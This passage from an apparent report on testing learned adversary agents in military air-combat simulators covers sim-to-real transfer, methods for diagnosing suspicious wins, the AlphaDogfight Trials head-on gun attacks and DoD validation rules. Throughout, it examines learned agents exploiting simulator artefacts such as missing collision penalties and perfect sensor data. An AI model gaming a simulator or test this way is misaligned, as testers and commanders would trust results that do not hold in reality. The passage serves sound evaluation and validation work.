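These penalties depend on accurate estimates of model error. DARPA's web page *AIR* lists two technical aims for the programme. One is fast and accurate models that capture uncertainty and improve with more data, and the other is AI that can fly in air combat beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors and long-range missiles. When the programme opened to bidders, DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI ‘reinforcements’ to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) reported plans for an 18-month first phase worth $30 million and a 30-month second phase worth $40 million.

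Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that it would use machine learning to build surrogate models of aircraft, sensors, electronic warfare and weapons. Surrogate models are fast approximations of slower models. BAE Systems won a $4 million contract for similar work on sensors, electronic warfare and weapons, according to Design Development Today's *BAE Systems Lands $4M DARPA Contract for Tactical Autonomy Program*.

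Lockheed Martin says it aims to match the real-world performance of the Defense Department's own systems. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 in Florida, with a human pilot able to take over, and that AIR would use such aircraft to test several agents. Such flights can expose errors in the model of an F-16, but they provide little evidence about a foreign fighter's radar. The announcement gives no figures for how well AIR's models predict real flights. James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

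DARPA's *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* programme (2026) goes further in using uncertainty to plan tests. DARPA asks bidders for an aircraft model that separates uncertainty in the model from uncertainty in the sensors and takes in flight data in real time. An AI test agent would then choose the next manoeuvre that is safe and should yield the most information. The solicitation gives an expected start date in the last quarter of 2026, so it is too early for results.

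The penalty keeps Red away from situations where the model is uncertain. CyPhER Forge would instead send the aircraft into some of those situations to collect the missing data. A test team could do the same for Red's tactics by having friendly aircraft fly the manoeuvres that the penalty discourages.

### Searching for tactics that should transfer

The transferability approach includes real-world tests in the search. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010) developed it for walking robots. They hypothesised that the best solutions in simulation often rely on things the simulator models badly, especially fast, dynamic movements. They therefore judge each controller by both its simulated score and how closely its real behaviour is expected to match the simulation.

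*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a search that evolves controllers in simulation and tries a few of them on the real robot. The search measures how much each tested controller's real behaviour differs from its simulated behaviour. It uses those measurements to estimate the difference for untested controllers, an estimate known as the transferability function. It keeps every controller that no other controller beats on both simulated performance and estimated transferability, and evolves new controllers from those.

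Applied to Red, the result might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Tactic | Simulated win rate | Predicted drop in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60 points |
| B | 70% | 10 points |
| C | 60% | 15 points |

The search discards C because B is better on both measures. It keeps A and B because each is better on one.

Koos and colleagues tried the method on a real four-legged robot with eight joints and, after only a few real experiments, found efficient controllers that transferred well. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) later used it to evolve a collection of walking gaits in one run. A collection of tactics would also suit a test team, since Blue ought to face more than one good opponent tactic.

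A test team can try only parts of a battle outside the simulator, whereas a robot can try out its entire task. Friendly aircraft can fly Red's approach route, and the team can compare the flown track with the simulated one, but these flights cannot show whether a foreign missile would hit at the end of the route. A more detailed simulator could supply some of the missing results, but its own errors would then affect the estimates.

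The predictions must also be based on comparisons with real outcomes. Li and Castor's programs could not make such predictions, because they learned from simulated outcomes and would predict a false win as readily as a true one. Even a properly trained predictor will sometimes be too optimistic, and the search will favour the tactics it overrates, through the same selection effect that inflates win rates. The team should therefore use its next real tests to check the tactics that currently look best.

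The estimates are least reliable for tactics unlike anything the team has tested, so a new and valid tactic may receive a poor transfer score. Keeping the win rate and the transfer score separate makes this mistake easier to correct, because tactic A stays on the list with its 90% win rate and a predicted drop that the team can investigate. A penalty might have trained Red out of using A before anyone saw it.

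## Investigating a suspicious win

When a learned Red wins in a way that looks wrong, the test team has to find out what the win depends on. The steps below run roughly from least to most work. The team can stop early if it finds a plain software fault and fixing it makes the win disappear. Blue's software has to stay the same throughout, or the team can't tell whether the correction or a change in Blue altered the result.

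### Replaying the run and cutting it down

The tester first replays the winning battle with the same software versions, settings, random seed and orders. If the result differs, something other than these inputs is affecting it. Researchers in autonomous driving call a test "flaky" when identical reruns sometimes pass and sometimes fail. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) lists poor synchronisation between the simulator and the software under test as one possible cause.

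People can also watch the battle in the replay, ideally with Red's view of the battle shown beside the true state. Goecks and colleagues found such visual tools essential for spotting unintended behaviour, and wanted better ones for understanding a commander's individual actions. A replay doesn't show which of Red's actions affected the outcome.

To find out which actions produced a suspicious win, the tester looks for the shortest sequence of learned actions that still wins. The tester hands part of the battle to a simple script, leaves the rest to the learned policy, and reruns it. If Red wins as often as before, the learned actions in the scripted part were not needed. Halving a 360-step Red Force Response battle five times leaves about 11 steps, provided the decisive moments don't straddle a cut. The tester can also remove aircraft one at a time. Each version needs many runs, since even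 100 runs leave a margin of error of up to ten percentage points in the win rate. There may be more than one such sequence, because Red may have two separate ways to win.

The team then writes one sentence saying why Red wins, such as "Red wins because its fighters turn away within a second of each Blue launch, and Blue's missiles run out of energy chasing them." This explanation is useful because it could turn out to be false, and the team can check how Red learns of a launch and how the simulator models a missile's energy. "Red wins by manoeuvring better" is too vague to check. Even a good explanation is only a guess at this stage, because people readily invent reasons for what they have just watched.

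### Removing one suspected cause at a time

The team tests the explanation by changing the suspected cause and nothing else. In the example, it would delay Red's warning of a launch. If Red's win rate hardly changes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If the rate drops sharply, the win depended on the instant warning. The win is then false only if real warnings are slower, which the team has to establish from evidence about the real sensor.

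Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, isolated causes this way with a small self-driving car. They replaced parts of the simulation with real equipment and counted the runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. One driving system used a camera and the other a lidar-type depth sensor. The table shows failures on the harder of two obstacle layouts in the same room.

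| Setup | Camera system | Depth-sensor system |
|---|---|---|
| Everything simulated | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
| Real car, simulated sensor data | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Real car, real sensor data with virtual objects added | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |
| Everything real | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |

The simulation made the camera system look hopeless on a layout that the real car handled every time, and it hid a weakness in the other system. The camera system did no better in a real car until the images were also real, which suggests that the simulated images caused its failures.

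For the depth-sensor system, Lambertenghi and colleagues also bypassed perception and gave the route planner the obstacles' true positions. The failures on the real car fell from four in eight to none, so the fault lay in how the system perceived obstacles. It had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data was too clean. The number of runs is small, but the pattern is hard to explain any other way.

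Testers can make such swaps only if the military simulator allows them. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023) describes an air-combat system from Norway's defence research establishment that stores each aircraft's true state separately from what other aircraft perceive. A policy can receive either one, so a tester could switch Red from true positions to perceived ones without changing the rest of the simulator.

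Correcting one suspected flaw at a time can miss a cause when two flaws give Red the same advantage. Suppose Red can locate Blue through either an information leak or an unrealistically good radar. Correcting only one changes nothing, so the team may wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the win. The team should therefore also make all the corrections together, then undo them one at a time.

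### Varying parameters and shortening the time step

When nobody knows the right value for a parameter, the team can run the tactic across all plausible values. If Blue's missile reaches somewhere between 90 and 110 km and Red wins at every distance in between, the uncertainty does not matter. If Red wins only between 99 and 101 km, the tactic is fragile, but it would still work if the missile's true range were 100 km and the enemy knew it.

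Parameters can also matter in combination. Five parameters with three values each give 243 combinations, and running each combination 100 times would take 24,300 battles. At the speed of Red Force Response, that is about a day on one machine, and testing a random sample of the combinations would take less time. Even a full sweep cannot test anything the simulator leaves out.

A suspicious win may also depend on the simulator's time step. A simulator calculates the battle at intervals and ignores what happens in between. With ten-second steps, as in Red Force Response, an aircraft flying at 300 metres a second moves 3 km at a time. It could cross a 2 km strip of radar coverage without being inside it when the simulator checks. With one-second steps it moves 300 metres at a time, so the simulator checks several times while the aircraft is in the strip. The tester should keep halving the step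 until Red's win rate stops changing.

Two other settings need care during this test. Red should still give orders every ten seconds, or the tester will have changed Red's reaction speed as well. The tester also has to convert any probability that applies per step. A 20% chance of detection every ten seconds is equivalent to about 2.2% every second, because

1 − (1 − 0.20)^(1/10) ≈ 0.022.

If the tester left the chance at 20% each second, the chance over ten seconds would rise to 89%, and Red might lose for that reason alone.

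If the win disappears as the time step shrinks, and these settings are right, the win depended on the coarse step. If the win remains, the simulator's equations may still be wrong. For example, LEAD's simulator leaves out gravity and air pressure to run fast, and a shorter time step would not correct this omission.

### Running the tactic in a second simulator

The second simulator should come from a different team, and Red should not have trained in it. A learned policy is easiest to move between simulators that use the same kinds of inputs and orders. LEAD can connect to other simulators through the High Level Architecture, a common military standard. Its policies set an aircraft's height, speed and course, and Strand and colleagues say other military simulators accept similar orders.

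Often the policy itself cannot run in a second simulator. The Army's two TigerClaw commanders, for example, could not simply have swapped simulators, because the StarCraft commander took map images as input and the OpSim commander took a list of features. A tester can instead write the tactic as a script, using the one-sentence explanation and the shortest winning sequence. The script should first win in the original simulator. If it doesn't, the team has not understood the tactic, and a loss in the second simulator would not be evidence about it.

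The best evidence on how often results carry over comes from studies of self-driving cars. The driving software corresponds to Blue, and a difficult road or badly placed obstacle corresponds to Red's tactic.

Sorokin and colleagues used a search program to find roads on which three lane-keeping systems drove out of their lane. They then replayed a sample of the failures five times in simulators that the search had not used, and counted a failure as valid only if it happened every time. On average, 47% of the failures found with one simulator were valid. The figure rose to 70% when the search used two simulators at once and favoured roads on which they agreed. The comparison is biased toward the pairs, because their failures had to recur in only one other simulator instead of two.

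Results also varied widely around the averages. With the same pair of simulators, 99% of failures were valid for one driving system and about 26% for another. The researchers suspect that differences in steering and in how the road looked caused some of the disagreements. In one simulator, the car could not turn as sharply as in the others.

Two simulators can agree on most scenarios yet rarely reproduce each other's failures. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one. The two gave the same result on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Nearly all of that agreement was on safe runs, and the car failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of scenarios. Between 6.5% and 25.4% of the failures in one simulator recurred in the other, depending on the driving system and on which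 simulator the failure came from.

The paper's figures imply that simulators with the same failure rates but unrelated verdicts would have agreed on about 78% and 67% of scenarios, so the observed agreement was no better than chance. Agreement might be higher in ordinary driving, because the researchers chose the tests partly by searching for dangerous scenarios, and small differences matter most in near misses. But a suspicious Red win also comes from a search. A test report should therefore give the share of Red's wins that recur, rather than the share of all battles with the same result.

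A loss in the second simulator does not prove that the win in the first was an exploit. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, multiplied the failure rates from two simulators to predict failures in a third, which closely modelled a particular small car. If a type of road caused failures half the time in one simulator and never in the other, the prediction was zero. The combined prediction tracked the third simulator's failure rates better than either simulator alone in four cases out of six, and worse than both in one. Multiplying the rates removes many false alarms, but it also discards any real weakness that one of the simulators cannot reproduce.

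### Replaying failures on a real car

A second simulator only approximates reality. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a simulated car with a real one-sixteenth-scale car, using three types of driving network. They first degraded the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and noise. The outcome was equally severe in both settings in 165 of 285 tests (58%), worse in simulation in 44, and worse on the real car in 76. Of 86 runs that succeeded in simulation, 25 failed on the real car.

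They also attacked the networks with image changes that an algorithm had calculated to steer the car the wrong way. The result was equally severe in simulation and on the real car in 20 of 36 tests, and worse in simulation in the other 16. So the simulator more often understated the harm from ordinary image problems, but it sometimes overstated the harm from optimised attacks. A learned Red's tactics are also optimised, so this is a reason for some suspicion, though 36 tests on three networks are thin evidence.

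The simulator may not have caused all of the disagreement. Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulated and real cars and drove each test for a single lap in each setting, so differences between the networks, or chance, could explain part of it.

### Why two simulators can share an error

Two simulators may use the same physics software, so a failure that recurs in both can still be false. Udacity and Donkey, two of the three simulators in the study of lane-keeping failures, both run on the Unity game engine and treat vehicles as rigid bodies. They would share any error in how Unity handles tyre grip. Shared software does not guarantee similar results, however. Biagiola and colleagues were trying to predict Donkey's failures, and BeamNG, which uses a different engine, tracked Donkey better than Udacity did in five cases out of six.

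Military simulators can share errors even if they have no code in common. Two contractors may model a foreign missile from the same intelligence estimate or use the same terrain map. The team should list what the simulators have in common before it treats a win in a second simulator as confirmation.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. It assumes that half of all suspicious wins are real. In the first row, the second simulator is independent and reliable. In the second row, 30% of false tactics rely on an error that both simulators share, so those tactics always win again in the second simulator. In the third row, the second simulator also fails to reproduce half of the real tactics, which the driving studies suggest is quite possible.

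| Real tactics that win again | False tactics that win again | Chance the tactic is real after a second win | Chance it is real after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 37% | 71% | 14% |
| 50% | 37% | 57% | 44% |

In the last row, the team learns almost nothing from the second simulator. A disagreement between the simulators is still useful, because the team can compare the two battles moment by moment to find where they first differ. That point often gives a better lead on the cause than the result does.

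### Having a person play the tactic

A tactic may obey every physical law and still need faster reactions or finer timing than a crew can manage. An experienced operator can test this by playing Red with realistic displays, controls and delays. LEAD's standard connection lets remote operators join a simulated battle. The operator should know the tactic in advance and have time to practise it, since the test is whether people can carry it out, not whether they would think of it.

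If the operator wins, the tactic does not need superhuman control, but the simulator's physics could still be wrong. If the operator loses, they may need more practice, or the tactic may be too hard for people, though a real enemy might give the difficult part to a computer.

Human trials are slow, so there are usually too few of them to give precise results. The human player in the StarCraft version of TigerClaw fought only ten battles, compared with 100 for the trained commander. If an operator wins 6 battles out of 20, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

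### An invented example

Suppose a scripted Red wins 150 of 500 battles against Blue (30%), and a learned Red wins 360 of 500 (72%). The replays suggest that the learned Red wins by turning its fighters away the instant Blue launches a missile. In this simulator, Red knows about each launch immediately and sees Blue's exact position. Sensor engineers supply realistic figures for noise and delay, and the team adds each to the simulator separately, then both together.

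The comparison is fair only if the scripted Red faces the same conditions. Here it attacks on a fixed timetable and hardly uses its sensors, so it wins 150 of 500 every time.

| Learned Red's sensors | Wins out of 500 | Win rate | Lead over scripted Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect and instant | 360 | 72% | 42 points |
| Realistic noise only | 330 | 66% | 36 points |
| Realistic delay only | 230 | 46% | 16 points |
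| Realistic noise and delay | 205 | 41% | 11 points |

Delay does most of the damage, as the explanation predicted. With both corrections, Red's lead falls from 42 points to 11, so about 26% of it survives. The 95% interval for the remaining lead is

0.11 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/500 + 0.41 × 0.59/500) ≈ 0.11 ± 0.06,

or roughly 5 to 17 points. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for what is left, though another simulator error could still be behind it.

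The 41% win rate shows how well Red's old policy works with realistic sensors, which it never trained with. The policy learned to wait for a launch warning because the warning always came in time, and it still waits now that the warning comes late. A real crew would know that its warnings were late and might turn away earlier, when Blue's aircraft lined up to fire. A Red trained with realistic sensors might also do much better than 41%, so the test does not establish that about three quarters of Blue's weakness was false.

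The team therefore has to train several new Reds from scratch, with the noise and delay in place, before it dismisses the tactic. If the new Reds win about 65% of battles by turning away early, Blue has a serious weakness, even though a real enemy could not have used the original version of the tactic. If they win about 42%, the perfect sensors probably explain most of the original lead. Before concluding this, the team should check that the new Reds had stopped improving, since noisy, delayed information is harder to learn from and may require longer training.

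The new Reds might also win 65% of battles in an entirely different way. The team would then have a new suspicious win to investigate, starting again with the replay.

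## The head-on gun attacks of the AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known suspicious win by a learned pilot came in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air-combat contest that DARPA held in 2019 and 2020. An agent from Heron Systems beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0, largely by flying straight at him and firing its gun. American pilots are not allowed to practise that attack, and the simulator left out several of its dangers. A tester can treat the agent as Red and the pilot as Blue, even though the contest did not test a Blue system, and ask whether a real enemy could win the same way.

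### The contest

Before trying software on real aircraft, DARPA wanted to know whether it could learn dogfighting, or close-range combat between fighters. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator around JSBSim, an open-source flight model (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). Eight teams spent less than a year developing agents for it. In the final between agents, in August 2020, Heron's agent beat Lockheed Martin's 16 kills to 4. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Heron's agent against other agents.

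The agent then fought "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course who flew with a virtual-reality headset, five times with guns only, from starting positions that favoured neither side. According to DeMay and colleagues, the agent relied on quick kills at the merge, the point where the two aircraft first meet. Banger lost all five fights. He survived the early merges only in the fifth, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight.

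DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) gives the score as 5–0, while Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, gives it as 15–0. Scharre's figure is probably the number of shots rather than fights. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, Commander Price counted 15 valid uses of the gun by the agent and none by Banger. The agent averaged three bursts per kill, so an average burst removed about a third of Banger's health.

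Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0, with shots from head-on and from the side. The human side's difficulty was therefore not specific to Heron's policy. But both agents had trained in the same simulator, so the second result does nothing to rule out a simulator artefact.

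### How the simulator scored a shot

The simulator had no bullets. Pope and colleagues, who built the Lockheed Martin agent, explain that an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a 2-degree cone, which means within one degree of the line through the attacker's nose. The damage per second at a distance of d feet was

D(d) = (3000 − d)/2500.

Gun damage was zero at a range of 3,000 feet and rose to 1 at 500 feet. A pilot lost if the aircraft's health reached zero or it flew below 1,000 feet. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

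Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other with a closing speed of v feet per second, and the attacker keeps its opponent in the cone the whole way. The aircraft take 1/v seconds to close each foot, so the total damage is

∫ (3000 − x)/(2500v) dx = 1250/v,

with x running from 500 to 3,000. At 1,250 feet per second, about 740 knots, the pass lasts two seconds and removes one full unit of health. Price puts the usual window for a head-on gun shot at around three seconds, which implies a slower closing speed and 1.5 units of damage.

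Pope and colleagues do not give the starting health, so we cannot be sure that losing one unit was enough to kill. Their account of the final suggests that it was. Their agent usually failed to survive the first head-on exchange, and Heron's agent finished the fight with little health left, about as expected if a good pass removed roughly all of an aircraft's starting health. But they also mention training fights that ended one step after the first hit. A step lasted a fiftieth of a second and could remove at most 0.02 units, so either the starting health was far below one unit or something else ended those fights.

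### Collision and the last 500 feet

Three quarters of the damage in a perfect pass comes from inside 1,750 feet, which at 1,250 feet per second is the final second of shooting. The attacker therefore does the most damage when it is in the most danger. The Center for Public Integrity describes Heron's agent veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Pope and colleagues do not list collision among the conditions that ended a fight.

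A tester can estimate how much the attack depends on this omission. If the attacker stops shooting and turns away x feet from the opponent, the damage falls to (3000 − x)²/(5000v), where v is the closing speed in feet per second. The table assumes a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, an exact collision course, an opponent that doesn't turn, and an attacker that can begin a 9 G turn instantly.

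| Attacker turns away at | Time left before collision | Distance moved aside | Damage done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 0.4 s | 23 ft | 1.00 |
| 800 ft | 0.64 s | 59 ft | 0.77 |
| 1,250 ft | 1.0 s | 145 ft | 0.49 |
| 2,320 ft | 1.86 s | 500 ft | 0.07 |

An F-16's wingspan is about 33 feet, so an attacker that keeps aiming at its opponent until they are 500 feet apart could well collide with it if the opponent doesn't turn. To miss by 500 feet, as US training rules require, the attacker would have to give up 93% of the damage it would otherwise do. But an attacker that passes at 145 feet still does about half the damage and could still win with two good passes.

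A successful attacker also has to avoid the wreckage. The Center for Public Integrity notes that when a pilot destroys an aircraft at very close range, his own engine may suck in debris. At these speeds, an attacker that destroys its target at 800 feet has about 0.6 seconds to get out of the way.

Pope and colleagues noticed that their agent stopped attacking inside 800 feet to prepare for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking. By the formula, stopping there forfeited up to 23% of the damage available in each pass, which may be why Heron's agent survived with a little health left. Pope and colleagues suspect the cause was their decision to give aircraft ten times the normal health in training, which made a good position later worth more than immediate damage. Their reward function may be a simpler explanation, because the published reward for having the opponent in the sights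 shrinks at short range and is only about 2% of its full value at 800 feet.

Pope and colleagues report that when the Lockheed Martin agent survived the first exchange, it generally went on to gain the better position. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but if they are right, a rule that counted no damage beyond 1,250 feet might have produced a different champion.

### Bullets, scatter and ammunition

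Real shells take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a crossing target, but in the simulator he only had to point at it. This error favours shots from the side much more than head-on ones, because a target flying straight at the gun hardly moves across the line of fire.

In the simulator, an attacker could also do damage at long range with shots that would really have missed. At 3,000 feet the edge of the cone is 52 feet from its centre line, about three times the distance from the middle of an F-16 to its wingtip. At 500 feet the edge is less than 9 feet from the centre line, so a shot in the cone would probably hit. The lower damage at long range may be a rough allowance for such misses.

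Pope and colleagues list fuel, but not ammunition, among the things the simulator tracked. A real F-16 carries about 500 rounds and can fire them all in about five seconds, enough for two passes of two seconds each. Unlimited ammunition therefore probably mattered little when the agent won at the first merge, though it could have mattered in a longer fight.

### Perfect information

The agents received the opponent's position, speed, attitude and rate of turn without sensor noise. They could also read the opponent's remaining health, which no real sensor measures. Jovanovich (2020), in *An Australian Perspective on Alpha Dogfight*, says that with current sensors, such complete awareness is possible only in simulation. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, said in Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* that the hardest part of a dogfight is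 perceiving what the opponent is doing. Pilots look for tiny changes in how the other aircraft is turning, which the agents received as numbers.

Banger also had some artificial help. His display showed both aircraft's health and the distance between them, and when the opponent was out of view, an icon pointed towards it. But he still had to find the other aircraft and follow it by eye.

Perfect information probably helped the agent less with the shot than with the manoeuvring before and after it. In a head-on attack, the opponent is straight ahead and less than 3,000 feet away, which is close to the easiest case for a sensor to track. To aim within one degree at 1,000 feet, the attacker must know the opponent's sideways position to within about 17 feet. After the merge, the opponent may be behind the attacker, where a nose-mounted radar can't detect it.

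When Pope and colleagues moved their agent to a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about one part in a million, which was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss or a loss into a win. They fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. Because the results changed in both directions, they don't show that noise would lower the agent's win rate. To test that, someone would have to add realistic noise and retrain the agent. Pope and colleagues list imperfect information as future work.

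### Speed and aim

The simulator accepted 50 control inputs a second, but Heron's agent made only about ten, according to Heron engineer Benjamin Bell in a live online question-and-answer session reported by Aviation Today (2020). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* therefore overstates the agent's speed when it describes adjustments at the "nanosecond level". Bell added that most of the competing agents seemed to act about 50 times a second, so faster control can't explain why Heron's agent beat them. Its slower rate forced it to fly smoothly and commit to a path that would keep the opponent in its sights. Ten well-judged corrections a second may still be more than a person can manage.

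Bell credits Heron's success mostly to aim. He told Sandboxx News that in the fights against Lockheed Martin, both aircraft were pointing at each other and doing damage, and Heron won when its opponent's nose drifted one degree off target. Justin Mock, a pilot who commentated for DARPA, spoke of "superhuman aiming ability" in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

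Price thinks a human pilot is unlikely to hit with a head-on gun shot, because the pilot has about three seconds to track, judge and fire while avoiding a collision. But he is confident that an AI using only the data already in his cockpit could take a valid missile shot faster than he could. This is one pilot's opinion about missiles, not guns, but it suggests that a computer's advantage in aiming doesn't depend entirely on perfect information.

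### G-forces

The agent's immunity to G-forces contributed little to its head-on kills. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agent stayed within the limits of a real F-16, and the early fights ended before sustained hard turns could tire a pilot.

In the fifth fight, the simulator favoured the human by sparing him the strain of high G. Price describes both aircraft circling at 9 G near the ground. In a real aircraft, Banger would have had to tense his leg and abdominal muscles to stay conscious. Price found about 30 seconds at 9 G in a centrifuge so tiring that he went home to nap. Banger sat in a chair at 1 G and still lost, so the lack of strain cannot explain the result.

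### Why pilots don't practise the shot

Price says that US training rules ban gun shots from the forward quarter, meaning from ahead of the target, because two aircraft pointing at each other may collide. Most pilots therefore do not habitually attack this way. Banger said afterwards that his training had limited him in a way the agent's had not.

The U.S. Air Force's *AIR OPERATIONS RULES AND PROCEDURES* (2020), in force at the time of the contest, sets rules for air-to-air training that don't bind an enemy. The ban on pilots making the agent's attack is a safety rule and doesn't limit real combat, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the attack. If the rule leaves American pilots unready for a head-on gun attack, Blue has a real weakness that isn't an artifact of the simulator.

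Pilots may be better prepared than this suggests. A Navy training syllabus, CNATRA (2006), has students practise defending against a "forward quarter attack", though it does not specify the weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports that Banger survived longer in each successive fight. The agent could not learn between fights, as Jovanovich points out, so Banger had an advantage in that respect.

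### The dispute over the result

Colonel Dan Javorsek of DARPA, who ran the contest, told Fortune (2020) that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), he says the agent may have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. He doesn't name one, but the unpenalized close pass is an obvious candidate, since the agent benefited from a maneuver that a real aircraft might not survive.

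Christopher Bassler, in CSBA's *The Future of Air Warfare*, objects that perfect data made each kill depend on reaction time at close range, which favours a computer. He also thinks future fighters are unlikely to duel with guns, because long-range missiles will settle most fights first. The second point is a good reason not to plan an air force around this contest, but it doesn't address whether the attack would work if a gun fight did happen.

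Scharre treats the head-on shot as a real advantage of machines over people. Gamers may call superhuman precision unfair, he argues, but "War isn't fair", and an air force would be glad to have it. Jovanovich thinks the contest was unfair to both sides in different ways, but that unfairness alone is unlikely to explain the result, because a dogfight after the merge is largely a physics problem that a computer should solve better than a person. A briefing from NDIA, a defence-industry association, calls it "not debatable" that pilots without AI help will lose to an enemy who has it, but five simulated fights against one pilot cannot support that claim.

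The sceptics are right that the 5–0 score is not an estimate of what would happen in the air, but the head-on attack doesn't depend on false physics. Under the simulator's generous damage formula, an attacker that turns away a full second before collision still does about half the damage it otherwise would. Perfect sensors and the lack of a penalty for close passes made the agent look better than it was, but its aim and its tendency to attack head-on could both carry over to a real fight.

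### What a real enemy could use

Which parts of the attack are available depends heavily on whether anyone is on board.

| Part of the attack | Crewed aircraft | Uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Exact knowledge of the opponent's movements and health | No | No |
| Aim within one degree | Probably, if software does the aiming | Probably, with good enough sensors |
| Holding aim down to 500 ft | Physically possible, but may kill the pilot | Yes, if the owner accepts losing the aircraft |
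| Turning away at 1,250 ft | Yes, for about half the damage | Yes, for about half the damage |
| Long turns at 9 G | Only briefly | Yes, if the airframe allows it |
| Ignoring peacetime training rules | Yes | Yes |

Bell told Sandboxx News that the agent would accept a neutral merge for a 51% chance of a kill. If the other 49% meant its own destruction, an aircraft that took that chance five times would have about a 3% chance of surviving all five. Few pilots would accept those odds, but a commander might if the losses were cheap drones and the kills were crewed fighters. Bell added that Heron could make the agent more cautious, so the level of risk it took came from its settings and was not a fixed part of the tactic.

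The largest unknown is how well the agent would aim with real sensors. DARPA's programme later flew the AI-controlled X-62A against an F-16 (Smithsonian Magazine, 2024), but the 2020 results alone cannot settle the question. They also do not show whether an agent retrained with noise, limited ammunition and a collision rule would still attack head-on. It might instead learn to fight more slowly for position, as Lockheed Martin's agent tended to, if that won more often.

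It is also unclear how much of Banger's defeat came from unfamiliarity. Breaking Defense reported that DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so other pilots could try to beat the agents. If pilots began to win after a few dozen practice fights, training could fix much of the weakness. If they kept losing to an agent with realistic sensors and a collision rule, the problem would be human aim and reaction time, which practice can improve only to a limited extent.

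## Validating the opponent against evidence about the real adversary

The AlphaDogfight Trials were an experiment, and no weapon's future depended on the score. When a US weapons programme uses simulation in place of live data in an operational test, officials normally have to validate and accredit the simulation first. The rules for doing so suit a simulated radar or missile fairly well, but they offer little guidance on validating a simulated enemy's decision-making, the part a learned opponent replaces.

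### What the US rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) governs simulation in operational and live-fire testing. It covers any model that supplies official results in place of required live data, including threat models, and it allows testers to simulate a threat when they cannot get the real one.

Testers have to compare the simulation with live trials under matching conditions, and calculate beforehand how many trials they need. They must not validate a model with data used to create, fit or train it. This rule is hard to follow for foreign equipment. If analysts build a missile model from six observed firings, they need other firings to validate it, because comparing it with the same six shows little more than that they copied the data correctly.

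Accreditation covers only the conditions for which validation is complete, because a simulation may be valid under some conditions and not others. Where testers have no live data, they can vary the inputs, compare the simulation with a more detailed model, or ask experts to review it. They can also validate its parts separately, or use a physical law to extend results from tested conditions to untested ones. They then have to report the limitations with the results. The lack of live data may still prevent accreditation for those conditions.

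The manual also requires estimates of statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows, and systematic error, which does not. An official report of a result like Red Force Response's 91% win rate would therefore need an estimate of how wrong the simulator might be, as well as a statistical margin of error.

### Where a learned opponent fits badly

The simulation manual has no separate procedure for validating an enemy's decisions. Its companion, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers the testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems but excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature. This exclusion mainly matters when Blue was trained by reinforcement learning. A learned Red used only as a test tool would fall under the simulation manual instead.

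The companion manual also covers test environments that combine real equipment, people in simulators and fully simulated forces. It tells testers to focus validation on how well the environment represents the US system's performance and its surroundings. That instruction does not mention the adversary, although a simulated enemy can decide the result of a test.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that there were not yet any published procedures or standards for validating machine-learning models. It calls the reward function the natural measure of a reinforcement learner's performance. A learned Red's reward measures how well it beats Blue, but not whether any enemy would fight that way.

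The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes closest to addressing this problem. It recommends testing against "realistic adversary AI" and warns that assumptions about adversary behaviour may not match real threats, but its section on adversarial testing doesn't explain how to establish that the AI is realistic. The only further reading that section suggests is a 2018 paper on testing autonomous vehicles.

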